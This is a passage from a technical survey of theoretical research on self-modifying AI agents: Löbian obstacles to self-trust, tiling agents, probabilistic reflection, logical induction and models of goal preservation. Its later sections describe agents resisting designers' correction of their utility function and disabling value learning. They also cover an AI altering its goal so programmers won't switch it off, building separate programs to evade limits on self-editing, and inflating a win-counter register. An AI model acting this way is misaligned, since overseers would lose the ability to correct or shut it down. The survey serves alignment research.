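4. PA plus D has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore disproves D, and D is false.

Each generation of a self-modifying system may therefore be able to justify building the next, but none can prove in Peano arithmetic alone that this will continue forever.

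Chains that carry more trust may not exist. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that there is no computable chain of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. A 2-consistent theory remains consistent when any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that…" is added to it, where the part after "such that" can be checked by calculation. Łełyk and Walsh explain how such conditions correspond to trust in particular kinds of theorem, so the question of trust can be answered for each kind of long-run claim.

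| Claim that a successor might prove | Can an endless computable chain trust all such proofs? |
|---|---|
| It never does X | Yes |
| It eventually does X | Yes |
| It does X infinitely often | Yes |
| It never does X after some point | No |

The table assumes that every theory in the chain proves only true claims of that kind. Without this assumption, complete trust is possible, as in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain. Łełyk and Walsh describe a similar chain by Albert Visser, in which each theory trusts everything the next can prove, but the theories prove some false "eventually" claims. Sound chains may also exist for the last row if no computer can list the theories, depending on how the list is encoded, but a program couldn't use such a list to choose its successors.

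The "no" in the last row applies to trust in *all* claims of that form. An agent with one particular goal might need less trust, so the theorem doesn't rule out an endless line of successors for an agent that aims to eventually stop doing X.

### An unknown number of steps

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other solution, every generation uses the same theory. It contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Under an additional rule, if κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement, that statement holds with κ−1 in place of κ.

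The agent's goal is to avoid disaster for the next κ steps, which is trivial if κ is zero. Suppose its successor takes over one step later and acts only if it can prove that its action will avoid disaster for κ steps from then on. The agent can conclude only that the action will avoid disaster for κ−1 steps. But one step has already passed, so if the handover itself is safe, the total is the κ steps the agent needs.

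The theory is consistent. If κ is 0, the rule never applies, so it can't cause a contradiction. If the rule holds when κ is some number n, then everything the theory proves is true for κ = n, which is what the rule requires when κ is n+1. By induction, the rule holds for any whole number κ.

According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, no generation ever discovers that κ has run out, because the agents never learn anything about κ and can always build the next generation. The approach therefore differs from descending trust, though the two may look similar. It is less clear what goal such an agent has, since people care about avoiding disaster for a century, or forever, and "for κ steps" means neither.

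### The button that nobody presses

Full self-trust would also be dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing, which leaves it in exactly the same position at the next step. It presses the button unless it can prove that the button will be pressed anyway.

If the agent trusts its future self, it can reason: "At the next step, I will either press the button or have a proof that it will be pressed later. Since my proofs are reliable, the button will be pressed either way, so I needn't press it now." The agent reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox.

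An agent that uses ZFC can't assume that its future proofs are reliable, so it can't use this argument, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what resolves the paradox in ZFC. They warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

If the agents' proof systems are sound, someone will always press the button, because an agent would leave it alone only after proving that someone will press it, and a sound system proves only true statements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain of full trust lacks this guarantee. With enough time to search for proofs, every generation could falsely prove that a later one will press the button, and none would press it.

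### Acting on "assertible" instead of "true"

Weaver tries to avoid the obstacle by changing what an agent must prove before it acts. A simple change would be to let the agent act on a statement A when it has proved that A is provable, even if it hasn't proved A itself. This helps the machine with the theorem-proving assistant, but it isn't enough. An agent that has proved "either the bridge is safe, or I can prove that the bridge is safe" seems entitled to cross, but it may be unable to prove either half, in which case the new rule doesn't let it cross.

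Weaver's solution adds the term "assertible", which roughly means that there is a perfect justification for asserting something. The agent can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it can't infer A from "A is assertible". It also can't assume that a statement about assertibility must be either true or false. Allowing either the second inference or this assumption would make the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" paradoxical.

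The agent's proof system can then prove that everything it proves is assertible, which is a limited form of self-trust. Weaver's licensing rule lets the agent act if it proves that the required condition is assertible. In the bridge example, both halves of the statement imply that "the bridge is safe" is assertible, so the agent can cross.

This is safe only if the starting axioms are sound. Suppose they are PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent, but Weaver shows that with the new term it proves "0 = 1 is assertible". Under the licensing rule, it could then justify any action. A system with sound starting axioms never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

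Approving a successor that acts on its own is harder, because the parent has to approve all its future decisions at once. Weaver's easiest answer is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. For a successor that does act, he gives each agent an unknown number, κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on, each one larger than the next. An agent acts if it can prove "it is assertible that it is assertible that … the action will succeed", with "it is assertible that" repeated as many times as its number. The parent gets one more repetition than its successor, which is just enough to approve the successor.

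All the agents use the same axioms, but no ordinary whole numbers satisfy all of them, because κ1 would have to be larger than every whole number. Whole numbers can satisfy any finite set of the axioms, so the axioms are consistent. Weaver calls the method "admittedly nonstandard" and suspects that any solution to the problem in its present form will also be nonstandard.

### Giving up some self-knowledge

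The proof of Löb's theorem relies on T proving that whatever is provable is provably provable. Under the corresponding principle for belief, called positive introspection, an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. The most widely used logics of knowledge and belief include or imply this principle. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that these logics become contradictory once the agents can consider self-referential sentences.

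Ahrenbach offers two logics without positive introspection. In the stronger one, an agent believes a claim only if it seems possible to the agent that it *knows* the claim. The weaker one requires only some evidence that the agent knows it. Without positive introspection, the proof of Löb's theorem fails at step 4, so these agents can believe that their beliefs are consistent without the usual contradiction.

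This doesn't help a system that acts on formal proofs, because there the principle is a fact about proof checking, and choosing a different logic of belief doesn't change it.

Ahrenbach's treatment of knowledge also leads to a contradiction if self-referential sentences are allowed. Both logics keep the rules that whatever an agent knows is true, and that an agent knows everything the logic proves. Let S be the sentence "the agent doesn't know S". If the agent knew S, then S would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know S. But that is S itself, so the logic has proved S, and by the second rule the agent knows it. This contradiction is close to one Richard Montague published in 1963, and it doesn't use positive introspection. To allow self-referential sentences about knowledge, Ahrenbach would have to weaken one of those two rules as well.

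### Trust with a time limit

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (July 2026) suggest that a system should simulate a program for at most T steps, evaluate the results and modify the program accordingly. Their proposal requires only approximate trust in the successor over those T steps, not proof that it is trustworthy forever. Because the check is a finite calculation, the system never has to prove that its own axioms are sound.

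The proposal gives up any guarantee about what happens after step T. Zhang and colleagues also accept that the system can't guarantee the best possible rewrites and only approaches that standard as T grows.

Repeating the check doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose T is 1,000, and an early version starts a process that will cause harm at step 5,000 unless someone stops it before step 3,000. Every check before step 4,000 will miss the harm, and by then it will be too late to prevent it. A longer horizon would help here, but simulating a successor for T steps takes about as long as running it, so a system can't look very far ahead.

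### Do real systems need to prove that they can trust themselves?

Bill Hibbard objected in 2014 that real systems learn statistically. A system that estimates how the world works from observations can't prove that an action will achieve its goal, so it has no reason to demand such a proof from its successor. This fairly describes existing self-modifying systems, which mostly rely on tests. The Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent them from modifying themselves this way.

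Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But they think a self-improving AI would probably use it to check source code when it needs to be very confident, and that similar problems are likely to arise even without formal proofs. The button argument, for instance, applies to any agent with enough trust in its successor's reasoning. Later work, such as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), studies agents that reason with probabilities instead.

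Another suggestion is to keep one level of the system fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 post by the AI researcher Abram Demski about his work on tiling, acknowledges that the obstacle may matter for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence. But the commenter would be more excited about research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, provided the resulting AI can still become very powerful.

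A fixed level can make self-trust unnecessary. For example, a fixed gate that checks each successor for an invariant doesn't have to prove that all its future decisions will be right. But the system can't improve the fixed part, and designers have to make sure it can't build a separate system that lacks this part.

Even if the obstacle prevents a system from proving that its successors are safe, an outside observer with stronger axioms may be able to prove it. Suppose that every version of the system takes an action only if it has a proof in PA that the action is safe, and may install any successor that follows the same rules. ZFC proves that all of PA's theorems are true, so an observer who accepts ZFC can prove, by induction over the versions, that none will ever take an unsafe action. The system can't give this proof in PA because the proof relies on PA's soundness, which PA can't prove.

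Giving the system the observer's axioms wouldn't remove the limit. The system could then prove that successors using PA reason reliably, but it couldn't prove this for successors using its new axioms. The observer can't prove in ZFC that ZFC is consistent either, and has to accept some axioms without a proof that they are reliable.

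## Results that replace proof with probability

An agent that acts on probabilities doesn't have to prove that its successor reasons correctly. In the example of the locked door, the parent only needs to think the door will very probably be locked if the successor is confident that it will be. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that any particular agent would approve its successors. A probabilistic agent needs sensible probabilities for claims about its own probabilities, and self-referential sentences make those hard to assign.

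### A sentence with a probability of exactly one half

Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can nearly do this with probabilities instead. The announcement, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley.)

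Christiano and his co-authors add a symbol P to the language, which stands for the system's own probabilities. They require these probabilities to be coherent. This means that one could assign weights to all the possible worlds in which the axioms hold, so that the probability of each sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. They can't also require the system to know all its probabilities exactly, because that leads to a contradiction much like Tarski's. Their reflection principle asks for slightly less. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

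if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

The system therefore knows each of its probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not always exactly.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* examines a sentence about its own probability, G, defined as "P(G) is below one half".

- If P(G) were below one half, the system would be certain that it was. But that is what G states, so P(G) would be 1.
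- If P(G) were above one half, the system would be certain of that too. G would then be certainly false, so P(G) would be 0.

P(G) must therefore be exactly one half. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range around one half. But it can't be certain that P(G) is exactly one half, because then it would be certain that G is false.

The proof that such probabilities exist goes roughly like this:

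1. Take the set of all coherent assignments of probabilities that give the axioms probability 1. Any mixture of two of them is also in the set, and so is any limit of them.
2. For each assignment Q, let f(Q) be the set of assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form "the probability of A is strictly between a and b", where the probabilities are Q's.
3. f(Q) is never empty, because the axioms don't restrict the new symbol P, so it can stand for Q.
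4. A small change in Q won't move a probability out of a range that it is strictly inside. Because of this, limits cause no trouble for f.
5. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to functions whose values are sets, then gives an assignment P that belongs to f(P). This P is certain of the right statements about itself.

### What the reflective system gets wrong

The small gap in the system's self-knowledge leaves it certain of a false statement about itself. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is below 1", where P(H) is the probability the system assigns to H. If P(H) were below 1, the system would be certain of that, so P(H) would be 1, a contradiction. P(H) is therefore 1, and H is false. The system's error about the value of P(H) is smaller than any positive number.

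The system also can't be certain of its own reflection principle. If it were, and knew that it gives equivalent sentences equal probabilities, it could repeat this argument about H. It would conclude that P(H) is 1 and that H is false, but it is already certain of H. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* notes that weaker principles might avoid this problem, but that nobody had found one that was true of the system, known to the system and still useful. An agent of this kind would have good self-knowledge but couldn't assume that its successor did too.

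Kakutani's theorem doesn't provide a way to calculate P, and no program can calculate it. If one could, another program could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, adding to the axioms either the sentence or its negation, whichever was more probable given the choices so far. It would never add anything with probability zero, so the result would be a consistent theory that settled every arithmetical question and had axioms a program could list, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

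A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* made a good objection, that the proof doesn't show that P can be defined in the language itself. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later answered it with a distribution defined by a formula and reflective about that same formula. A program can produce a series of estimates that approach each of this distribution's probabilities, but there is no general way to tell when an estimate is close. In the original theorem, P(G) has to be one half, so the commenter was wrong to guess that probabilities of only 0 and 1 would satisfy the theorem and make it trivial.

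### A market in mathematical claims

A system that can run must use probabilities it can compute, so they can't be fully coherent. Ordinary probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, while a real reasoner has to calculate the digit first.

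"Logical Induction" models a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 per cent. Each day the market sets new prices, and a theorem prover adds to its list of proved sentences. Traders are programs that decide each day how many shares to buy or sell at each possible set of prices. A trader's computing time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

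A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains aren't. Its possible gains and losses on a given day come from valuing its shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems proved by then. A market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked only about $5 and gains 50 cents every day after that. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If "A or B" is a theorem, a trader who buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares worth at least $10.

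A trader's orders must change continuously with prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so no price would balance the market. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues build a logical inductor in four steps:

1. List all the permitted traders.
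2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down their trades so that no copy can lose more than its budget.
3. Combine all the copies into one firm. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 1/2^(k+b), so the firm can never lose more than $2.
4. Each day, use Brouwer's theorem to find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. On day n, it can gain at most $1/2^n.

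The firm's total gain is always less than $1, so no trader can exploit the market. If one could, the firm could too, because some copy of that trader would make unlimited gains while the rest of the firm could lose only a limited amount.

### Predictions with and without a date

A logical inductor can learn patterns long before the theorem prover can check them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all its inputs. For large enough n, the inductor assigns probability close to 1 by day n to the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, even if running it would take far longer than n days.

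A logical inductor is less help with questions that have no time limit. Suppose ZF is sound, so that the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF never halts. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that an inductor based on ZF assigns on day n to "this machine halts within f(n) steps" tends to zero. But the probability it assigns to "this machine halts at some time" settles at a value above zero, because ZF can't prove that the machine runs forever.

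### What a logical inductor expects of its later beliefs

The inductor's prices for claims about its own prices become accurate too. For each day n, there is a sentence stating that the inductor's price for that same sentence on day n will be below 50 cents. The sentence's price on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows, much like the probability of G. Unlike with G, anyone can check the sentence afterwards by calculating the price precisely enough.

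Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". Roughly, the probability a logical inductor gives a claim, conditional on later giving it more than 95 per cent, is at least about 95 per cent.

The exact theorem in *Logical Induction* takes more care. Let A(n) be a claim that an efficient program can write down on day n, and count it as 1 if true and 0 if false. Choose a later day f(n), a threshold p(n) and a small margin δ(n), subject to some conditions on how hard they are to calculate. Let W(n) be a weight that depends on the price of A(n) on the later day. It is 0 if that price is no higher than p(n), 1 if it is above p(n) + δ(n), and in between it rises in a straight line. If E stands for what the inductor expects on day n, then

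E[A(n) × W(n)] ≥ p(n) × E[W(n)] − error(n),

where the error tends to zero as n grows.

The theorem uses a gradual weight instead of a sharp cut-off because a sentence can refer to its own price. Let A(n) be "the inductor's price for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If that price is 50 cents or more, A(n) is false by definition. With a sharp cut-off at 50 cents, the theorem would still require the inductor to give A(n) a probability of at least one half in that case.

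The theorem also helps little with rare events. If the probability the inductor assigns to its later price exceeding the threshold approaches zero, both expectations in the formula also tend to zero, and the inequality holds whatever the inductor's beliefs about A(n). So the theorem does not guarantee sensible trust in later warnings that the inductor considers very unlikely.

The theorem doesn't cover a successor with different code either. It is about one inductor's own later prices, and a new system might set its prices differently.

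### No way to know how long to wait

All these guarantees concern what happens as n grows and do not restrict the inductor's beliefs on any particular day. If someone changed its prices for the first million days to nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor.

No program can calculate in general how long to wait for good prices. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence, a day after which its price would stay above 99 per cent if it were a theorem, and similarly for 99.9 per cent and so on. We could then determine whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was below one of these thresholds after the corresponding day. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below 100 per cent. But no program can determine which sentences are theorems of a consistent system like PA or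 ZF.

The construction also requires far too much computation to be practical, because it finds each day's prices by brute force. If the firm traded in 100 sentences and the search covered only prices in whole cents, it would have more than 10^200 possible combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use", but they hope the theory will lead to practical methods, as theories of ideal prediction have in machine learning.

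### An agent that leaves its later choices alone

An agent's accurate beliefs about its later beliefs are not enough to determine whether it will want to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues study this question for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The agent's policy is a table with one action for each observation it might make, and its memories count as part of the observation. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they change other entries in the table. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. For example, a robot might use a soldering iron to alter its own circuits, or only pretend to.

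The choice of decision rule matters because many rules give agents a reason to replace them. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that would pay is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent refuses because it gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, it would therefore have had a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

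Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason. The agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations, so it pays without having to rewrite itself.

A version of this theory that chooses the entire policy at once is easy to analyse. Suppose the world is fair, meaning that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its utility. Any policy that includes rewrites then has the same outward behaviour as some policy without them, so rewriting is never better. But this version has to plan every future choice in advance, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent can't predict its successor's actions.

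The more interesting version chooses one action at a time, without knowing exactly what the agent will do later. The main theorem is that this agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, under five assumptions:

- Each rewrite changes the response to only one other observation, and can't force a further rewrite.
- A rewrite is worth exactly as much as its harmless lookalike would be if the agent were already going to make the forced response.
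- Consider the best pair of actions, one now and one later. If the agent takes the best action now and assumes only that it will later find and make that pair's second choice, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues call this "faith in joint argmax", where argmax means the option with the highest value.
- The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair.
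- The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule later, even if it doesn't know what the rule will recommend.

For example, a delivery robot has to choose a route now, and will have to decide what to do if its battery runs low.

| Choice now | Value if it recharges later | Value if it drives on later |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 6 |
| Long route | 8 | 3 |

The robot could take the short route and rewrite itself so that it always recharges. Is that better than leaving the later choice open?

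1. By the fairness assumption, the rewrite is worth 10, the same as taking the short route and recharging anyway.
2. No rewrite can be worth more than the best pair in the table, which is also worth 10.
3. By the faith assumption, the robot expects at least 10 from taking the short route if it will later make the choice that belongs to the best pair.
4. It is certain that this is the choice that will look best by itself at the time, and certain that it will make that choice.
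5. Taking the short route without a rewrite is therefore worth at least 10, so the rewrite is no better.

The assumption about coordination is needed. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, and can't remember its first choice. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice will be red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2. But pressing green while rewriting itself to press green the other time is worth $10, so the agent would rewrite itself.

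A more basic limitation of the theorem is that "never strictly prefers" allows ties. If a safeguard doesn't affect expected utility, the agent has no reason to either keep or remove it.

The faith assumption can also hold because the agent is overconfident. If the robot expected 12 from leaving its later choice open, it would still decline the rewrite, even if its later self was going to drive on and earn 6. Because the expectations in the theorem are the agent's own beliefs, its confidence in its successor could be stable and badly mistaken.

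Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the faith assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also need probabilities that can refer to themselves, which logical induction doesn't provide in the right form. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes them a bad basis for commitments. The inductor prices only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence listing all those prices would be far too long to be among the sentences priced. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might fix these problems, but leave a realistic theorem as a conjecture.

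### When foresight is imperfect

A 2026 follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces perfect faith with faith that may fall short by some amount ε. The proof uses the faith assumption only once, so a rewrite can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. Small errors in the last two assumptions add to this bound in the same way.

If the robot expects only 9.6 from its later self, the rewrite worth 10 looks better by 0.4. An agent that always takes the best-looking option would make the rewrite, however small the difference. So the agent can keep choosing not to rewrite itself only if the error in its estimates shrinks as it learns.

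*Tiling Without Omniscience* gives conditions under which the average error over all rounds tends to zero. One set requires that the agent's current action does not affect the probabilities of its later responses, and that one current action is best whatever the agent does later. A weaker condition, which the agent can check, is also sufficient but may exclude the best policy.

The agent can avoid these restrictions by exploring, which means trying every combination of present and later actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. This is reasonable for a robot that loses a few minutes on a bad route, but not for a system where one combination causes permanent harm. The method also requires the average reward from each combination to stay the same over time.

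An average error that tends to zero still allows infinitely many large errors. If an agent made an error of size 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and no other errors, it would make 1,000 errors in the first million rounds. Its average error would be 0.001 and still falling.

In the follow-up, each rewrite still changes only one response, and successors use the same system of beliefs as their predecessors. The paper leaves open what happens when a successor forms beliefs in its own way, which is the case that matters most for a system that builds something smarter than itself.

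### One expectation and endless rewrites

An agent that reasons with probability can expect its successor to do well without predicting the successor's actions or proving that the successor's reasoning is sound. The Löbian obstacle made this kind of trust difficult for agents that rely on proof.

A change that raises expected utility can still carry a small chance of disaster. Suppose an agent can keep its present program, which is certain to earn a utility of 98, or install a successor with a 99 per cent chance of earning 100 and a 1 per cent chance of earning nothing. The successor's expected utility is 99, so the agent installs it. A rule that required proof of safety would block the change.

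In principle, the agent's utility can cover the whole future, so that a single expectation accounts for every later rewrite. The agent's decision then depends on one estimate about an unlimited future. If the agent instead judges one rewrite at a time, its errors can add up even as they shrink. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, and misjudging the nth rewrite can lower it by up to 1/n. These limits tend to zero, but over a million rewrites they add up to about 14.4, which is more than the whole range of utility, so they guarantee nothing about the total loss.

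The sum of the errors has to stay small, as with the error budget of a statistical gate, but neither logical induction nor the tiling theorems establish that it does over an unlimited series of rewrites.

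## Models of agents that decide whether to change their own goals

The agents in the tiling theorems could rewrite their responses, but their utility functions stayed the same. An agent that can also rewrite its utility function could in principle end up pursuing anything. Its goal may still be easier to predict than its actions. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

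His reason is that an agent has to decide on a change before it happens, so it judges the new goal by the goal it has now. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who suggests it burn them instead. The agent refuses because a future spent burning books is terrible by its present goal. One can predict this refusal without knowing which books the agent will buy or how it will look after them.

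Omohundro expects the rest of the program to change a great deal. Even if designers made a system averse to editing its own code, it might build a separate program to run the improved version.

An agent can also keep its goal unchanged and still do something its designers didn't want. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function is the number in that register, it can raise the number without playing chess or changing its goal.

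### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model and found that it holds for only some agents. At each step, the agent chooses what to do in the world and also which policy or utility function it will have at the next step. Each step earns a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less:

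value = u(1) + γu(2) + γ²u(3) + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, an agent can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The formula leaves open which utility function supplies the numbers, and whose actions the agent expects. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will keep following its present policy even after a rewrite.
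- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but expects the new policy to choose its actions after a rewrite.

One example is a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose its chess earns 0.6 per step while it is trying to win, and 0.1 once it isn't. The rewrite takes effect after the next move, so that move still earns 0.6.

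| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent expects the new function to give it a score of 1 at every step, which adds up to 10. The realistic agent calculates 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5, because it foresees that its later self will play badly and it uses its current goal to score that play.

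Everitt and colleagues prove that in every environment, it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to set its utility to 1 forever. They warn that the agent might then care only about surviving to keep receiving that utility, although it might equally be indifferent to being switched off.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting its goal, so it may ruin itself by accident. An earlier proof of goal preservation, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), relied on a rule that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. This rule would stop the ignorant agent in the example, but only because the agent rates rewriting and not rewriting equally. If the rewrite also seemed to save a little computing time, the agent would make it.

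### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that changes its goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it pursues the old goal until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards.

In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic gave the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. She will lose the desire to paint it unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one.

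I think both sides are right about different agents. Not pressing the button is a mistake if Marian wants the wall to be blue, but not if she only wants to succeed at whatever she wants at the time. Rationality alone doesn't determine which kind of agent she is. Omohundro's argument therefore works for agents that judge the whole future by their present goal, and a forecaster would have to check that the system does this.

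### What the realistic agent preserves

The main theorem of Everitt and colleagues is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts is also optimal by its original utility function. The proof is by induction:

1. Suppose that the agent's present policy is optimal by the original utility function.
2. Consider a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. It can't make up for this after other observations, because the original policy is already optimal there.
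3. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so the successor's expected utility is lower than that of keeping the original policy.
4. The agent therefore doesn't install that successor. Any successor it does install is optimal, and the same argument applies to the next rewrite.

The theorem is about behaviour, so the stored utility function may change. For example, the chess agent could replace "win games" with "follow this list of moves" if the list gives an optimal move in every situation the agent could reach. Someone who inspected the code would find a different goal, but the agent would play just as well.

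The guarantee also applies only to situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. If a fault made the agent take an action it would never have chosen, the agent might behave badly from then on.

A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix a mistake in its original utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that even if the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people want, a realistic agent would want to turn this learning off, because each change would make its later self worse at achieving its present goal. If it did, a forecast based on the learning rule in its specification would be wrong.

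### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

Omohundro described three exceptions to goal preservation:

- The utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for storing a different one.
- It might take up so much memory that deleting parts the agent never expects to use is worthwhile.
- The agent might gain by showing others that its goal has changed, for example by adding a desire for revenge that deters attackers.

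*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the last of these. In its main story, an AI that cares only about making paperclips has worried its programmers, who may switch it off. Suppose it could make 1,000 paperclips, but has a 90 per cent chance of being switched off first if it keeps its goal, so its expected total is 100. If it changes its goal to give equal weight to the programmers' wishes, they will leave it on and it will make 500, so the change is an improvement by its original goal.

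A promise to respect the programmers' wishes wouldn't be enough, because they would expect the AI to break it once it could do so safely. Changing its goal works only if the programmers can see at least part of its utility function.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations don't depend on its utility function. The programmers' reaction breaks that assumption.

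Miller and colleagues also suggest that many AIs in fierce competition might each give up their original goal a little at a time, until they all had almost the same goal. They argue for this informally, without a proof. If they are right, a forecaster would learn more from studying the competition than from reading an AI's original utility function.

### Agents that are almost rational

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model but drop the assumption of perfect rationality. They consider agents with four kinds of imperfection:

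- The agent may choose an action whose expected value is up to ε below the best available.
- Its utility function may differ from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
- Its probabilities for the next observation may be wrong by up to ε.
- It may discount the future too steeply.

Only imperfect choice can make the losses grow exponentially over time, and discounting is the reason. Suppose that a bad choice of successor will cost the agent an amount δ from step t onwards. At the start, this loss counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent can overlook a loss of up to ε, so the later loss can be as large as

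δ = ε / γ^(t−1),

up to the most that any agent could still earn. With γ = 0.9, the possible loss grows by about 11 per cent a step.

For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and a chain of successors acts perfectly for 66 steps, then does everything wrong forever. Measured from the start, the loss is less than 0.01 out of a possible 10, so the agent may accept it. But from step 67 on, it loses everything it could still have gained. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same thing can happen after 917 steps.

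An agent that perfectly maximizes a slightly wrong utility function doesn't decline like this, because it refuses any successor that would do worse by that function, so the error doesn't grow. The same reasoning applies to wrong probabilities and to impatience. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, an agent with the wrong utility function loses at most 0.2, and one with the wrong probabilities loses at most about 1.65.

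A loss that doesn't grow can still be huge from the start. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It then values the next seven steps more than all later steps combined, so it would choose seven perfect steps followed by nothing over seven empty steps followed by perfect ones forever. If each perfect step is worth 1 before discounting, then under the correct discount factor the option it chooses is worth about 7 and the one it rejects is worth about 93.

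Tětek and colleagues also measure loss against what an ideal agent could still achieve from the same point, so they don't count damage already done. An agent that loses 0.02 at every step has lost a total of 20 after 1,000 steps, even though its performance isn't getting worse.

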